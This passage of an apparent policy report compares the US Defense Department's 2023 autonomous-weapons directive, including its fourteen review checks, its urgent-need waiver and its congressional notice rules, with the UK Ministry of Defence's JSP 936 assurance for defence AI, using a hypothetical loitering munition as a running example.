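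Officials must verify that the testing plans will establish the weapon's reliability "to a sufficient standard consistent with the potential consequences" of an unintended engagement or outside interference. A munition meant for farmland with villages would therefore need stronger evidence than one meant for empty desert. The principle is sensible, but the directive doesn't set a number of trials or a maximum error rate.

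Scharre expected the work on minimum thresholds to help determine how safe and reliable an autonomous weapon must be to be approved. However, none of the fourteen checks requires a weapon to meet the thresholds, so officials could treat them as a requirement or as one consideration among several.

Before the weapon is fielded, tests must also show that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. If munitions started to attack bulldozers, a correction that took a month might be quick for military procurement but far too slow for the people on the ground. A correction that substantially changed the algorithms could also require another senior review.

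### Interfaces, deactivation and training

Before fielding, officials must verify that trained operators can readily understand the weapon's design and its interface (the screens and controls). The directive's general policy gives the example of an interface that clearly indicates which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. A trial could test this by pausing the display at random moments and asking soldiers which mode the munition was in and what it was about to do.

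The interface must also give "transparent feedback on system status". This could mean showing the operator only the munition's position, remaining flight time and radio connection, or also showing which vehicle it is about to attack and the software's confidence level. The directive doesn't specify which, though the additional information would be much more useful to an operator with a few seconds to stop a mistake.

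Operators also need clear procedures for activating and deactivating the weapon's functions. They must be able to stop every attack only if the weapon is operator-supervised, and other autonomous weapons may also go to the senior review. If the search mode had no radio link, the army might argue that switching the mode off before launch counted as deactivating it.

The training check applies to commanders as well as operators, which matters because a commander who never touches the controls may choose the search area. Both groups must use the training, tactics and doctrine to understand what the weapon's autonomy can and can't do in realistic conditions. The check's only threshold is that the training be "adequate". The evidence could include examinations in which officers predict how the munition would behave in fog or among decoys. The directive separately requires the services to certify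 that operators have been trained to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment.

### The AI principles and the legal review

The 2023 text brought the Pentagon's AI Ethical Principles into the review. The Secretary of Defense had adopted them in February 2020, and according to Scharre it was unclear until 2023 how they related to the directive. There are five:

- **Responsible:** personnel exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care, and remain responsible for the AI.
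- **Equitable:** the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- **Traceable:** relevant personnel understand the technology, and its methods, data sources and documentation are open to audit.
- **Reliable:** the AI has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests it within those uses throughout its life.
- **Governable:** the department can detect unintended consequences, and can disengage or deactivate deployed systems that behave in unintended ways.

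The principle of responsibility repeats "appropriate levels" without setting a threshold. Traceability requires more, and might oblige the munition's developers to produce records of the pictures used to train its software, so that an auditor could see whether any showed bulldozers. Governability could fill part of the gap on deactivation, since a munition that nobody could recall after launch would be hard to reconcile with that principle. The army might reply that "deployed" in the principle refers to the whole stock of munitions, which it could withdraw from service.

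The five principles are too general to serve as test criteria. The directive makes the under secretary for research and engineering and the chief digital and artificial intelligence officer responsible for turning them into "concrete, testable requirements." It also requires consistency with the department's 2022 strategy for responsible AI, which, according to Breaking Defense, is an attempt to turn the principles into evaluation criteria, research priorities and reusable code.

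Even before fielding, officials verify only a prediction, that the use of AI "will be" consistent with the principles. Both AI checks apply only to weapons that incorporate AI, which the directive's glossary doesn't define. They might not cover an autonomous weapon that uses hand-coded rules to compare radar signals with a stored library.

The two legal checks are the easiest to verify, because lawyers have either completed a review or they haven't. The checks don't explicitly require the lawyers to have found the weapon lawful, but a separate rule allows the services to support only weapons consistent with applicable law.

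### Two reviewers and the search mode

Suppose the search mode comes up for approval before formal development. The operator would draw the box using hour-old reconnaissance video. Simulations suggest that one attack in fifty would hit something other than the chosen model of tank. The vice chairman wants to approve the design, but the under secretary for policy doesn't.

They would agree on much of the list. The munition has geographic and time limits, the test plan is thorough, and the preliminary legal review is complete.

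The vice chairman and the under secretary disagree about whether the attack involves enough human judgment. The vice chairman points out that a person chooses the place, the time and the type of target, and can call off the attack. The under secretary replies that civilians could have driven into the box since the video was taken, and wants the operator to have a live view. The directive supports both positions because the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances.

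They also disagree about what should happen if the enemy jams the radio link. The design lets the munition keep searching until its time runs out. The vice chairman thinks this satisfies the directive, which requires a weapon to stop or ask the operator only when it can't stay within its limits. The under secretary argues that being able to call off an attack was one of the operational limits, so the munition should stop when the link drops.

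The vice chairman and the under secretary also disagree about the simulated error rate. The vice chairman compares the munition with artillery, which might do more damage to the same area, and considers one wrong target in fifty acceptable. The under secretary compares it with the munition's own column mode, in which a person picks out the vehicles. The directive doesn't prescribe a comparison. It also matters a good deal whether the wrong targets are mostly inflatable decoys or mostly farm vehicles.

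Trials before fielding could settle some of this disagreement. Both officials would probably refuse approval if operators needed 20 seconds to call off an attack and had only eight, but they might still disagree if operators succeeded nine times in ten.

### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The 2012 list had five checks before development and six before fielding. The three new numbered checks are the one on non-targets and the two on AI principles. The revision also changed the wording of several others:

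| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Officials' duty | "Shall ensure" that the weapon meets the criteria | "Will verify" that it does |
| Human judgment | Appropriate levels of human judgment | Same standard, now tied to the planned use of the weapon; rules of engagement that officials can reasonably expect now count too |
| Limits | Time only | Time, area and other conditions |
| Non-targets | No check | New check before development |
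| Failures | Minimise the probability "or" consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements or loss of control | Minimise the probability "and" consequences of failures; monitoring regime added |
| Testing | Plans, then tests under realistic conditions | Same, with proof of rapid reprogramming added |
| Training | Adequate training, tactics and doctrine | Unchanged |
| Interfaces | "Traceable" feedback on status | "Transparent" feedback on status |
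| AI principles | No check | New checks at both stages |
| Law | Preliminary review, then a complete one | Same |

The Department of Defense's 2012 policy required engineers to design semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles and aircraft so that, if communications failed, they would not select and engage new targets by themselves. The 2023 policy omits this rule, which was separate from the fourteen checks. The department may have thought it redundant, because a semi-autonomous weapon is by definition intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. But the rule gave engineers a specific requirement for handling one of the most likely failures in war.

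Critics paid more attention to the weakening of "ensure". The 2012 directive required testing and training to "ensure" that weapons would work as anticipated, while the 2023 version required them to provide "sufficient confidence" of this. Scharre called this a softer requirement, and Human Rights Watch counted six uses of the new phrase. The phrase appears in the directive's general rules on policy, responsibilities and testing, not in the fourteen checks. The new wording is more realistic, since no test programme can guarantee how a weapon will behave against an inventive enemy, but officials must now decide how much confidence is sufficient.

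Human Rights Watch also objected to the removal of the word "control" from several passages. The 2012 checks referred to failures that could lead to "loss of control of the system". The corresponding 2023 checks on testing refer to "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system". An unnamed Pentagon official told campaigners that the change was for "technical accuracy", and that people had asked how control differed from judgment. Human Rights Watch prefers "control" because it covers both the decision to use force and the physical ability to prevent it.

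The change affects weapons that stop obeying their operators because of a software fault. In ordinary language, this is a loss of control even if no enemy is involved. Under the 2023 text it is a failure, which developers must reduce to an acceptable level, but the checks no longer list it as a separate danger.

The definition of an unintended engagement also changed. It used to cover force "resulting in damage to" people or objects that operators didn't intend to target, and now covers force "against" them. Human Rights Watch feared the change would exclude indirect harm, such as the effects on civilians of damage to infrastructure. The Pentagon official said the aim was to broaden the definition. The new text still includes unacceptable collateral damage, so the fear seems somewhat overstated, though "unacceptable" depends partly on the commander's intent.

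Horowitz, one of the officials responsible for the revision, played it down as "relatively minor clarifications and refinements" and explained that the department has to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. According to Army Recognition's *US DoD updates autonomy in weapons system directive*, Pentagon leaders believed the 2012 text was still fundamentally sound.

Some outside experts considered the clarification important in itself. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that the text was meant to give a green light to commanders and project managers, who would now know which criteria they had to satisfy. Scharre similarly thought it supplied the procedure for reviews that the old directive had required but not explained. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch was less pleased, saying it was "not a policy of self-restraint".

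The 2023 list is more demanding than the old one, especially on area and non-targets, but a service can also prepare for it more easily, because a project manager who knows the fourteen checks in advance can design a weapon to pass them. A regulator would normally want this. Whether the list restrains anyone depends on how strictly officials interpret "appropriate", "adequate" and "sufficient".

The revision kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", and Scharre wrote that changing it would have been very significant. The update the White House ordered in June 2026 could still change it. Horowitz expected more continuity than change from the administration's policy, but Breaking Defense reported that how its safeguards worked in practice would depend heavily on the details of the new directive.

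## Waiving the US review for urgent military need

Any of the three senior officials could normally block the loitering munition's search mode by refusing to approve it. In a war, though, its supporters could ask the deputy secretary of defense, the Department of Defense's second-highest official, to waive the senior review. Paragraph 4.2 of the department's 2023 directive allows a waiver "in cases of urgent military need".

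Only the four officials who carry out the review may request a waiver: the under secretaries for policy, for research and engineering, and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Any of them can make the request without the others' agreement. If the under secretary for policy refused to approve search mode, the vice chairman could ask the deputy secretary to waive the review. The army and commanders in the field can't apply themselves, so they would have to persuade one of the four.

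Suppose a war starts while the army is still testing search mode. The enemy shoots down most of the reconnaissance drones that operators rely on in column mode to pick out a formation, so the army wants search mode at the front within three weeks. The need is real, but losing those drones also makes it harder to know whether civilians are in the search area.

### What a waiver removes and what it leaves

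The deputy secretary can waive "the requirements in this section and Paragraph 1.2.c". "This section" is Section 4, which contains the fourteen checks and the rules on reviewing modified weapons. Paragraph 1.2.c requires senior approval at both stages. The rest of the directive stays in force, and Paragraph 1.2.c describes the senior approvals as additional to the requirements in other policies.

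| Subject | Still required after a waiver | No longer required |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | A design that allows appropriate levels of it (1.2.a); certified training for operators (2.9.b) | Proof to senior officials, before fielding, that the weapon and training allow it |
| Time and area | Testing and training that give sufficient confidence the weapon keeps to its limits (1.2.a) | Senior officials' check of the design |
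| Risk to non-targets | The law of war, but no separate design rule | The check that design and plan account for this risk |
| Testing | Verification, validation and realistic trials, with more tests after changes (Section 3) | Senior officials' check of the plans and later of the tests |
| Law | A legal review (2.9.c) | Senior officials' check that lawyers have completed it |
| AI principles | Consistency with them (1.2.f) | Senior officials' check of this |
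| Use in war | Appropriate care and compliance with the law of war and rules of engagement (1.2.b, 2.12) | Nothing |

The testing duties in Section 3 apply however a service buys the weapon. They include looking for unexpected behaviour, testing resistance to cyberattack and confirming that engineers can quickly reprogram AI software on new data. The army would have to do all this for search mode.

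However, Section 3 mostly covers what the testing must include, and the directive makes fielding depend on that testing in Section 4. The general policy states that testing "will provide sufficient confidence" in a weapon, which implies that most of it happens before fielding, and other Pentagon rules may set deadlines. But after a waiver, the directive would not require anyone outside the army to confirm that the trials were finished before the munitions reached the front. The exceptions are major programmes and any others that the director of operational test and evaluation has chosen to oversee. The director approves the plans for their operational trials and evaluates whether the weapons have met the standards.

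The legal review also loses some outside scrutiny. The services must still have lawyers review any "intended acquisition, procurement, or modification" of the weapon. For weapons that go to senior review, the Pentagon's general counsel also coordinates on legality. A waived weapon skips senior review, so the service's own lawyers might assess it with less involvement from the general counsel.

The check on non-targets has no close equivalent elsewhere in the directive. Testers might still discover that the munition confuses bulldozers with tanks, and a commander would have to take that into account before each attack. But no rule would require an official to consider, before the munition was fielded, whether its design and the plan for using it dealt with the problem.

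The drafting is also flawed. The deputy secretary's waiver power doesn't expressly extend to Paragraph 2.12.c, which requires combatant commanders to prevent any use of a weapon outside the exemptions "without specific approval in accordance with Paragraph 1.2.c". On a literal reading, a commander could receive a weapon under a waiver and still be forbidden to use it. The Pentagon would presumably treat the waiver as a substitute for the approval, since the waiver would otherwise be pointless.

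### The narrower clause of 2012

The Department of Defense's 2012 directive also allowed waivers, but not of "the requirement for a legal review". The 2023 text dropped this exception. The services must still conduct legal reviews, because both versions separately require them. But the old exception meant that lawyers had to finish their work before each stage, even if the deputy secretary waived everything else on the list.

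The 2012 clause said that the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition *and* the chairman of the Joint Chiefs could request a waiver. This could mean that all three had to ask together, so that none could use a waiver to get around a colleague's refusal, or that each could ask separately. The 2023 text uses "or", so one official can ask alone.

The old clause also required an urgent military "operational" need. The new clause drops that word, which makes it easier to argue that a waiver could serve a general build-up against a rival, even when no particular operation is planned.

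### What counts as urgent, and for how long

The directive doesn't define "urgent". A need for a weapon within three weeks to stop an armoured advance would surely qualify, but the Pentagon also uses the word for much slower work. When the directive came out, the department's purchasing rules had a special route for urgent needs, open to equipment that could be fielded in less than two years. Paragraph 4.2 doesn't adopt that standard.

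The paragraph also doesn't limit how long a waiver lasts. The deputy secretary could restrict search mode to one front, to 500 munitions or to 90 days, but doesn't have to impose any condition. The directive doesn't specify what evidence should accompany the request, and it doesn't require the deputy secretary to give reasons to anyone inside the department.

The directive also doesn't make clear what happens after a waiver ends. It requires senior review of any non-exempt autonomous weapon that officials haven't "previously reviewed and approved", which would include a waived weapon, so the army would seem to need approval at that point. But approval must come "before fielding", and soldiers would already have been using the munition for months. The directive has no procedure for reviewing a weapon already in service under a waiver, and no rule that units must stop using it in the meantime.

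### Notice to Congress

Congress has partly closed this gap. Section 1061 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026 requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the congressional defence committees in writing within 30 days of issuing any waiver under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The secretary must give the reasons for the waiver, identify the weapon or technology involved and state how long the waiver is likely to last.

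The notice must be unclassified, though the secretary may add a classified annex. The same section adds legal reviews to the Pentagon's annual report to Congress on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The duty to report waivers also applies to any successor to Directive 3000.09, so the update the White House ordered in June 2026 can't remove it.

Having to state a duration should make it harder to accidentally leave a waiver open-ended, although "indefinite" might be a permissible answer. The reference to a "technology" suggests that one waiver could cover a whole family of weapons, which the directive neither allows nor forbids.

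Congress only receives information under this section; its consent isn't required. A weapon could be in combat for four weeks before the committees learned of it. The secretary doesn't have to publish the notice, or to report later on how the weapon performed. The section also doesn't cover weapons that a service has classified as exempt from review, because they don't need a waiver.

### Known waivers and the pressure for speed

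No waiver was publicly known by early December 2026. This is weak evidence that none has ever been granted, because the Pentagon reveals little about the reviews themselves. In November 2023, its spokeswoman would not say whether the Pentagon was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon for deployment (Bajak, 2023, *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*). Tan found no reports by July 2026 that the United States had authorised offensive weapons of this kind, and no direct official denial that it had.

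A programme like Replicator might have led to a waiver request. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced it in August 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous vehicles within two years and keep pace with China. According to Bajak, it was expected to force hard decisions about which AI was trustworthy enough to deploy, including on weapons. Hicks had signed the 2023 directive and, as deputy secretary, would also have decided on any waiver, so she would have had to weigh a request against a deadline she had set in public.

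There is no sign that Replicator changed the approval rules. The directive applies to prototypes placed in operational use and to every purchasing route, so an autonomous weapon bought under the programme would have needed the senior review unless an exemption applied. The programme's second phase focused on defence against drones. It is now called Domestic Shield, and a Pentagon counter-drone unit runs it, according to Joint Interagency Task Force 401's *Joint Interagency Task Force Marks 6 Months With Accelerated Delivery* (2026).

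Secretary Pete Hegseth gave this task force more influence in a memorandum dated 28 September 2026. The memorandum, described in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026), requires officials to treat delays in approving counter-drone equipment as operational risks. The Pentagon's summary, reprinted as *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026), gives the details. Lawyers should generally finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. Anyone who denies a request to use counter-drone equipment must send the task force a written rationale. If an official hasn't acted within 30 days, the applicant notifies the secretary's office.

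Hegseth issued a corrected version of the counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported that officials must record each delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". The correction mostly changed which lawyer handles the paperwork. Completed legal reviews now go to the general counsel's office through the task force's legal adviser. The correction also deleted a sentence about coordinating a "fielding review" with a deputy general counsel.

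Neither the Pentagon's summary nor the press accounts mention Directive 3000.09, and nothing in them waives the senior review. Most of the weapons concerned probably don't need the review, because a supervised gun that shoots down drones over a staffed base falls under the base-defence exemption. A gun at an unstaffed depot would need it. The three senior officials might then count as approval authorities under the memorandum and have to explain any refusal in writing, but the summary describes no duty to explain an approval.

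The counter-drone memorandum is stricter than paragraph 4.2 in one respect. It encourages interim, conditional or time-limited approvals, but only when testing supports a finding of low or manageable risk. A similar rule for waivers would let the army field search mode quickly for a fixed period, but only if it had some test results.

### Whether the waiver is justified

The argument for a waiver is that delay can also kill people. If the munition could stop an armoured column that would otherwise overrun a town, waiting for three officials to work through a list would be hard to defend. Hegseth applied the same reasoning to counter-drone weapons, writing that protection "will not be delayed by self-imposed restrictions". The deputy secretary, who decides whether to grant a waiver, outranks the three under secretaries, and the lawyers, testers and commanders keep their duties under a waiver.

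Human Rights Watch considers the waiver one of the directive's loopholes and wants the Pentagon to limit its use and make reviews transparent. The group is particularly concerned about weapons that target people. The directive's exemptions don't cover autonomous weapons that select people as targets, but a waiver would let the Pentagon field even these without the senior officials' approval.

The directive sets no minimum length for a senior review, and three officials with a complete file could in principle decide in an afternoon. Preparing the file usually takes months because it requires trials, training and legal analysis. The waiver would therefore save little time if the army still did all that work before fielding the weapon. A large time saving would probably mean that the army had postponed or shortened some of the work, which would make the remaining checks weaker than they appear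 in the directive.

Some evidence suggests that the Pentagon doesn't always follow its own rules, even without a waiver. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Officials told the auditors that AI projects, including weapons, didn't always closely follow the department's guidelines. The projects surveyed included weapons for target recognition. This gives less reason to trust that other checks would catch problems when the senior officials' review is waived, though it doesn't show that anyone skipped a legal review or a required trial.

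Congress could strengthen those checks by putting them into law, so that the Pentagon could not drop them by rewriting the directive. The Senate's draft defence bill would do this for some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons, NOTUS reported in June 2026.

### Urgent purchases in the UK

British forces buy equipment for current or imminent operations through what the Ministry of Defence calls urgent capability requirements. JSP 936 lets project teams tailor its requirements, so a team making an urgent purchase can adjust the amount of assurance work to suit that purchase.

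The legal review is harder for Britain to set aside than for the United States, because Article 36 of Additional Protocol I makes no exception for urgent purchases. British lawyers can speed up the review, but a minister can't cancel the treaty obligation with an internal order. The American duty to review the munition's legality comes only from the Pentagon's own directives, which it can rewrite.

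## How UK assurance under JSP 936 works

JSP 936 adds duties to the ordinary process by which the UK Ministry of Defence designs, buys and uses equipment. It does not create a separate review for autonomous weapons like the one in the US directive. A JSP, or Joint Service Publication, is a type of internal rulebook. Part 1, the ministry's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), contains the directions. It uses "must" for compulsory actions and "should" for recommended good practice.

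Suppose the British Army wants the loitering munition from the American example. JSP 936 covers both modes if they use AI to recognise vehicles, because its scope depends on the technology and not on who selects the target. A version with only column mode would then still be covered by JSP 936, although it wouldn't need the US senior review.

### Judging how a system works

The ministry keeps no list of acceptable and unacceptable systems. The cover note to JSP 936 explains that compliance depends on how a system does something, not on what it does. The same idea could therefore pass or fail depending on choices people make at any point in the system's life.

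For example, one munition in search mode might spend 30 minutes over empty desert with a live radio link, while another might spend six hours over farmland without one. Both perform the same function, so a ban that described only function could not cover the second without also covering the first.

The ministry accepts that some ideas might be impossible to deliver responsibly, but considers it "much more likely" that a team could make an idea comply. It expects teams to achieve meaningful human control by changing either the system or the larger system around it. For instance, the army could leave the munition's software unchanged and have a second drone watch the search area.

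A drawback of JSP 936 is that it does not rule out any type of weapon in advance, even one that selects people as targets. Paragraph 52 only requires the team to count the "targets of military action" among the people affected by the system and to assess the effects on them.

### Legal advice and the risk rating

The team must seek legal advice at the start of the project and again at any relevant stage (paragraph 47). If the system's lawful use depends on certain controls, the team must explain them to the people concerned (paragraph 48). For example, one control might require the army to launch the munition only over areas it has recently watched.

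Part 1 doesn't mention the Article 36 weapons review by name, though the treaty still requires one for the munition. The ministry's AI ethics panel, which brings together officials and outside experts, discussed this gap in May 2024. According to the minutes, the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel* (2024), participants thought future guidance should cover these reviews.

The team must also carry out an ethical risk assessment at the outset, and again if a material change to the project alters the risk (86). The analysis of effects on people must cover every mode and level of autonomy (54), so the team can't assess column mode and assume that search mode is similar. Each use of AI then gets a rating that combines the likelihood of harm with its severity (88). The rating determines who must approve the project:

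| Rating | Level of approval |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent under secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or exceptionally ministers |
| Major | A body for the whole of defence, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation responsible, such as the Army, which may delegate the decision |

The rating reflects residual risk, which is the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended. One safeguard is an operator who can call off an attack. If the team assumes that operators will catch most mistakes, search mode's rating might drop from severe to moderate. The Army could then approve its own munition, and an optimistic assumption about human control would get less scrutiny as a result.

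Using residual risk still makes sense, because judging weapons by their risk without safeguards would give nearly all of them the highest rating, and teams would gain nothing by making them safer. But a team rarely has evidence at the start that its safeguards work.

Paragraph 89 singles out "AI in kinetic effects", which roughly means AI in weapons that cause physical damage. Teams must refer such projects to the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, the ministry's AI policy team, if the ethical risk "warrants top-level departmental ownership" (90). On the most natural reading, a weapon project reaches the top level of the department only if its risk is rated high enough. The Pentagon's directive, by contrast, requires the three officials' approval for any autonomous weapon outside the exemptions, however safe its developers think it is.

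If an approved system behaves outside acceptable bounds in service, the forces must take it out of use until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it (91).

### The Responsible AI Senior Officer

Each of the ministry's main organisations must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, or RAISO (100), who must ensure that its AI projects have appropriate assurance (101). If a project accepts more ethical risk for the sake of military effectiveness, the RAISO must ensure that someone identifies and manages that risk (93). When the ministry's procurement arm hands the munition over to the Army, the Army's RAISO must understand and accept the risk of using it (102). Each organisation's board must also send the second permanent under secretary a yearly statement of AI ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence (99).

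RAISOs make sure that their organisation has the right procedures and training, and a way to pass serious problems upwards. They don't develop, test or certify systems. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a public report based on RAISOs' statements, describes the role as "strategic and facilitative, not operational or technical". By October 2025, 17 organisations had nominated a RAISO, including the three armed services, the nuclear weapons maker AWE and the Oil and Pipeline Agency.

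A RAISO works for the organisation that wants the weapon, which limits the post's value as an independent check. JSP 936 recommends that large or ethically risky projects also have an ethics manager and an independent means of ethics assurance (105). The ethics manager may hold another job in the organisation, such as safety manager, if competent and independent enough (106).

JSP 936 is also somewhat unclear about when a RAISO must be told of a project. Those in charge of "medium or high risk" projects must inform the RAISO (104), but the rating scale has no such grades. A team whose munition is rated "moderate" would have to guess whether the duty applies.

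### Designing the human and AI team

JSP 936 treats the people and the AI as a team and requires an analysis of which functions each will perform in every mode (125). The analysis must help ensure that people remain accountable for the system's effects and in control of them. For search mode, it might record that an officer chooses the area and the model of tank, the software picks the vehicle, and an operator can call off the attack until five seconds before impact. The project team would then have to justify why the operator cannot call off the attack in the last five seconds, or change the design.

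The table separates the compulsory requirements that bear on human control from the recommended ones, with their paragraph numbers.

| Subject | Must | Should |
|---|---|---|
| Overall standard | Have context-appropriate human involvement that achieves meaningful human control, throughout the system's life (footnote to 35); consider how greater autonomy reduces human decision-making (35) | None |
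| Responsibility | Establish human responsibility and define the means of control (49b); state where people are involved and who is accountable in each context of use, and re-examine this if the context changes (58) | None |
| Legal controls | Explain to those concerned any controls that keep use lawful (48) | None |
| Limits | Define the operating context and constrain the system's behaviour, for example in area or time (75) | None |
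| Understanding | Ensure that the relevant people understand the system and its outputs (49c); analyse how much each group needs to understand (61) | Give each group suitable explanations (62, 63); make models interpretable, with measures of uncertainty (167) |
| Design | Divide functions between people and AI (125); apply human-centred design (119) and the ministry's human-factors process (121); set acceptance criteria and involve users in testing (122) | Design interfaces that let users understand the system's behaviour (123) |
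| Advice from AI | None | Identify other sources of information (42) and the AI's influence on the result (43) |
| Training | Train and supervise staff until they are competent (185) | Consider how users will learn when to trust the system (130) |
| Use | Monitor the environment and the AI's performance (179, 180); withdraw a system that exceeds acceptable bounds (91) | Have an expert check outputs that support risky decisions (180) |
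| Oversight | Appoint a RAISO (100) | Have an ethics manager and independent assurance for large or risky projects (105); record why AI is preferable, if the risk is major or above (28) |

Under JSP 936, most duties to analyse a system and assign responsibility for it are compulsory, but much of what an operator would rely on during an attack is only recommended, including a clear interface and an indication of the software's confidence level. Under the US directive, a weapon cannot be fielded unless trained operators can readily understand its interface. A British team must still ensure that operators understand the munition, but has more freedom to decide how.

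The acceptance criteria in paragraph 122 are the closest JSP 936 comes to a pass mark for human control. For example, a team could require that 95 out of 100 trained soldiers call off an attack on a bulldozer in time. However, the team chooses the criterion, and the ministry sets no minimum.

The overall standard appears in a footnote. The glossary of Part 1 only expands abbreviations, so it defines neither "meaningful human control" nor "context-appropriate human involvement". *Laying the Groundwork* adds a little by linking human involvement to the legal obligations of each person's role, but this requires little more than the law already does.

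### The assurance argument

Engineers often present the evidence for a system as an assurance case, a document that states a claim about the system and explains how the evidence supports it. Part 1 doesn't require a document with that name, but *Laying the Groundwork* describes assurance in the same way, as gathering evidence and structuring it into a logical argument for decision-makers. The pieces of this argument come from several parts of JSP 936, and the team must also add any safety risks specific to AI to the equipment's wider safety case (191).

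For the munition, the argument might begin with the claim that search mode is acceptable over open desert for 30 minutes. The team would support this claim with its analysis of who does what, the results of trials with soldiers, and the software reliability tests that JSP 936 also requires. The team would also have to show what happens when the munition is outside the conditions it was designed for, including when an enemy causes this (209). The argument must provide more confidence when the risk is higher.

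Three paragraphs affect how strong this argument has to be. Paragraph 207 allows for some wrong outputs if the overall result is acceptable. Paragraph 208 lets a team argue that the AI is no riskier than the technology or human decision-making it replaces. But paragraph 206 forbids using AI where the difficulty of assuring it presents too much risk.

The case for search mode could depend on which comparison is made under paragraph 208. As in the imagined American review, the same error rate may look acceptable when compared with artillery but not with an operator who picks out the vehicles. JSP 936 doesn't specify how to choose between these comparisons or how much risk is too much under paragraph 206.

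### Tailoring and the "aiming point"

Even requirements worded as "must" can have exceptions. JSP 936 accepts that some AI applications may be unable to comply with some requirements and calls for a "demonstrably responsible approach" in such cases (paragraph 17). The team must then assess the additional risk and manage it with the project's other risks (18). The JSP 936 term for this is tailoring.

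If a foreign manufacturer refuses to reveal which pictures it used to train the munition's software, the team can't meet the requirement to document where the training data came from (202). It could record the gap as a risk, run extra trials of its own and restrict the munition's use to places like those in the trials. This is better than pretending to comply, and it may be better than rejecting a useful weapon because its training data is undocumented.

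Part 1 doesn't name an official who must approve tailoring or list requirements that teams may never tailor. An American waiver needs a decision by the deputy secretary of defense and a notice to Congress, whereas a British team might set aside a requirement through ordinary risk management. Limits outside the tailoring rules still apply to the team, which can't tailor the law and presumably can't remove human involvement altogether, since the ministry's 2022 policy paper rules out weapons without it.

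The cover note also describes JSP 936 as in many ways "the aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. Organisations that can't yet comply should understand the risk and "plan a route to compliance", but the note sets no date for complying.

Urgent purchases put the most pressure on this flexibility. The ethics panel discussed them in May 2024, and participants doubted that the ministry should trade robustness and reliability for speed. They suggested that if a deadline cut testing short, a system might have to be easier to explain to compensate. That could be hard, because explaining an individual decision by a machine-learning system can be impossible, as JSP 936 acknowledges (60).

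### Part 2 and the Practitioner's Handbook

The ministry hasn't published Part 2, which contains the guidance for the risk assessment. *Supporting Resources*, a page on a military ethics training site made with the ministry's research laboratory, gives Part 2's title as the *Defence AI Ethical Risk Assessment Toolkit* and tells readers without access to ask their contacts in the ministry.

Another page on the site, *The UK's AI Principles*, describes much of the content. Part 2 starts with five questions: what the team wants to achieve, why it is using AI, whom the system might affect, where the forces will use it, and how it might fail. Under the first question, the team must list any human decisions that the AI will replace, support or inform. Under the last question, it considers misuse and the downsides of not using the system. Part 2 also has a tool for identifying the people affected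 and a page of questions on each of the ministry's five AI principles. A separate internal library of past projects lets teams see how others dealt with similar concerns.

These questions would help a conscientious team, and the one about human decisions directly addresses human control. The training page doesn't include the criteria for distinguishing moderate from severe risks. It refers readers to JSP 892, the ministry's general manual on risk, and to guidance that is still emerging. The page's own list of ratings omits "severe".

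The Defence AI Centre, which gives the ministry technical guidance, has also issued an *AI Practitioner's Handbook*. According to Whittaker's *AI and Defence*, an undated law firm summary, the handbook sets out recommended activities, evidence requirements and routes for escalating problems. It provides templates for model cards, which record a model's purpose, performance and limitations, and describes system cards, which cover the wider system. A system card would suit the munition better, because the risk depends on the radio link and the operator as well as the recognition model. The handbook's section on law, ethics and governance was still in development when Whittaker wrote.

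### Evidence of practice

*Laying the Groundwork* is the fullest public account of how the organisations apply JSP 936, and it describes implementation as "formative". Over half had introduced AI ethics guidance and training, and several had updated their internal policies. Some had adapted the central assurance framework to their own work. A minority reported not yet using AI.

Every RAISO statement identified a need for skilled people, and the report describes their shortage as the most significant challenge. The shortage matters for nearly every step in JSP 936 because the rating, the division of functions and the assurance argument all depend on expert judgment. Some organisations relied on technical experts who supported the RAISO alongside their main jobs. According to the report, turning the general policy into practical guidance for particular uses "remains an ongoing task".

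The report is weak evidence that JSP 936 restrains anyone. It relies on the organisations' own statements and doesn't count projects by risk rating. It doesn't mention any weapon that the ministry refused, delayed or redesigned because of JSP 936. Outsiders therefore can't easily assess its conclusion that governance "matches the level of AI activity".

Officials were taking the policy seriously before its publication, according to the ethics panel's minutes. The Army described a new AI centre to support its senior officer for AI ethics, and the Submarine Delivery Agency explained how it was fitting AI into its existing safety procedures. Participants warned against letting the risk assessment become a "mere tick-box exercise", and thought that commanders who deploy AI would need more than basic training. One suggestion was for manufacturers to build in a "dial for human involvement" so that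 users could set the limits. The Army could then, for example, require a live confirmation before each attack near a village and relax the rule over open desert.

A smaller rule, in paragraph 40, requires products made with AI, such as documents, to be labelled as such. *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026) used a freedom of information request to report that the ministry leaves it to individual staff to verify AI-generated information. This suggests that the ministry would also struggle to establish how well staff follow the labelling rule. It doesn't prove a breach, because JSP 936 exempts common office tools where the risk is low. The finding also concerns policy documents, which are far removed from weapons.

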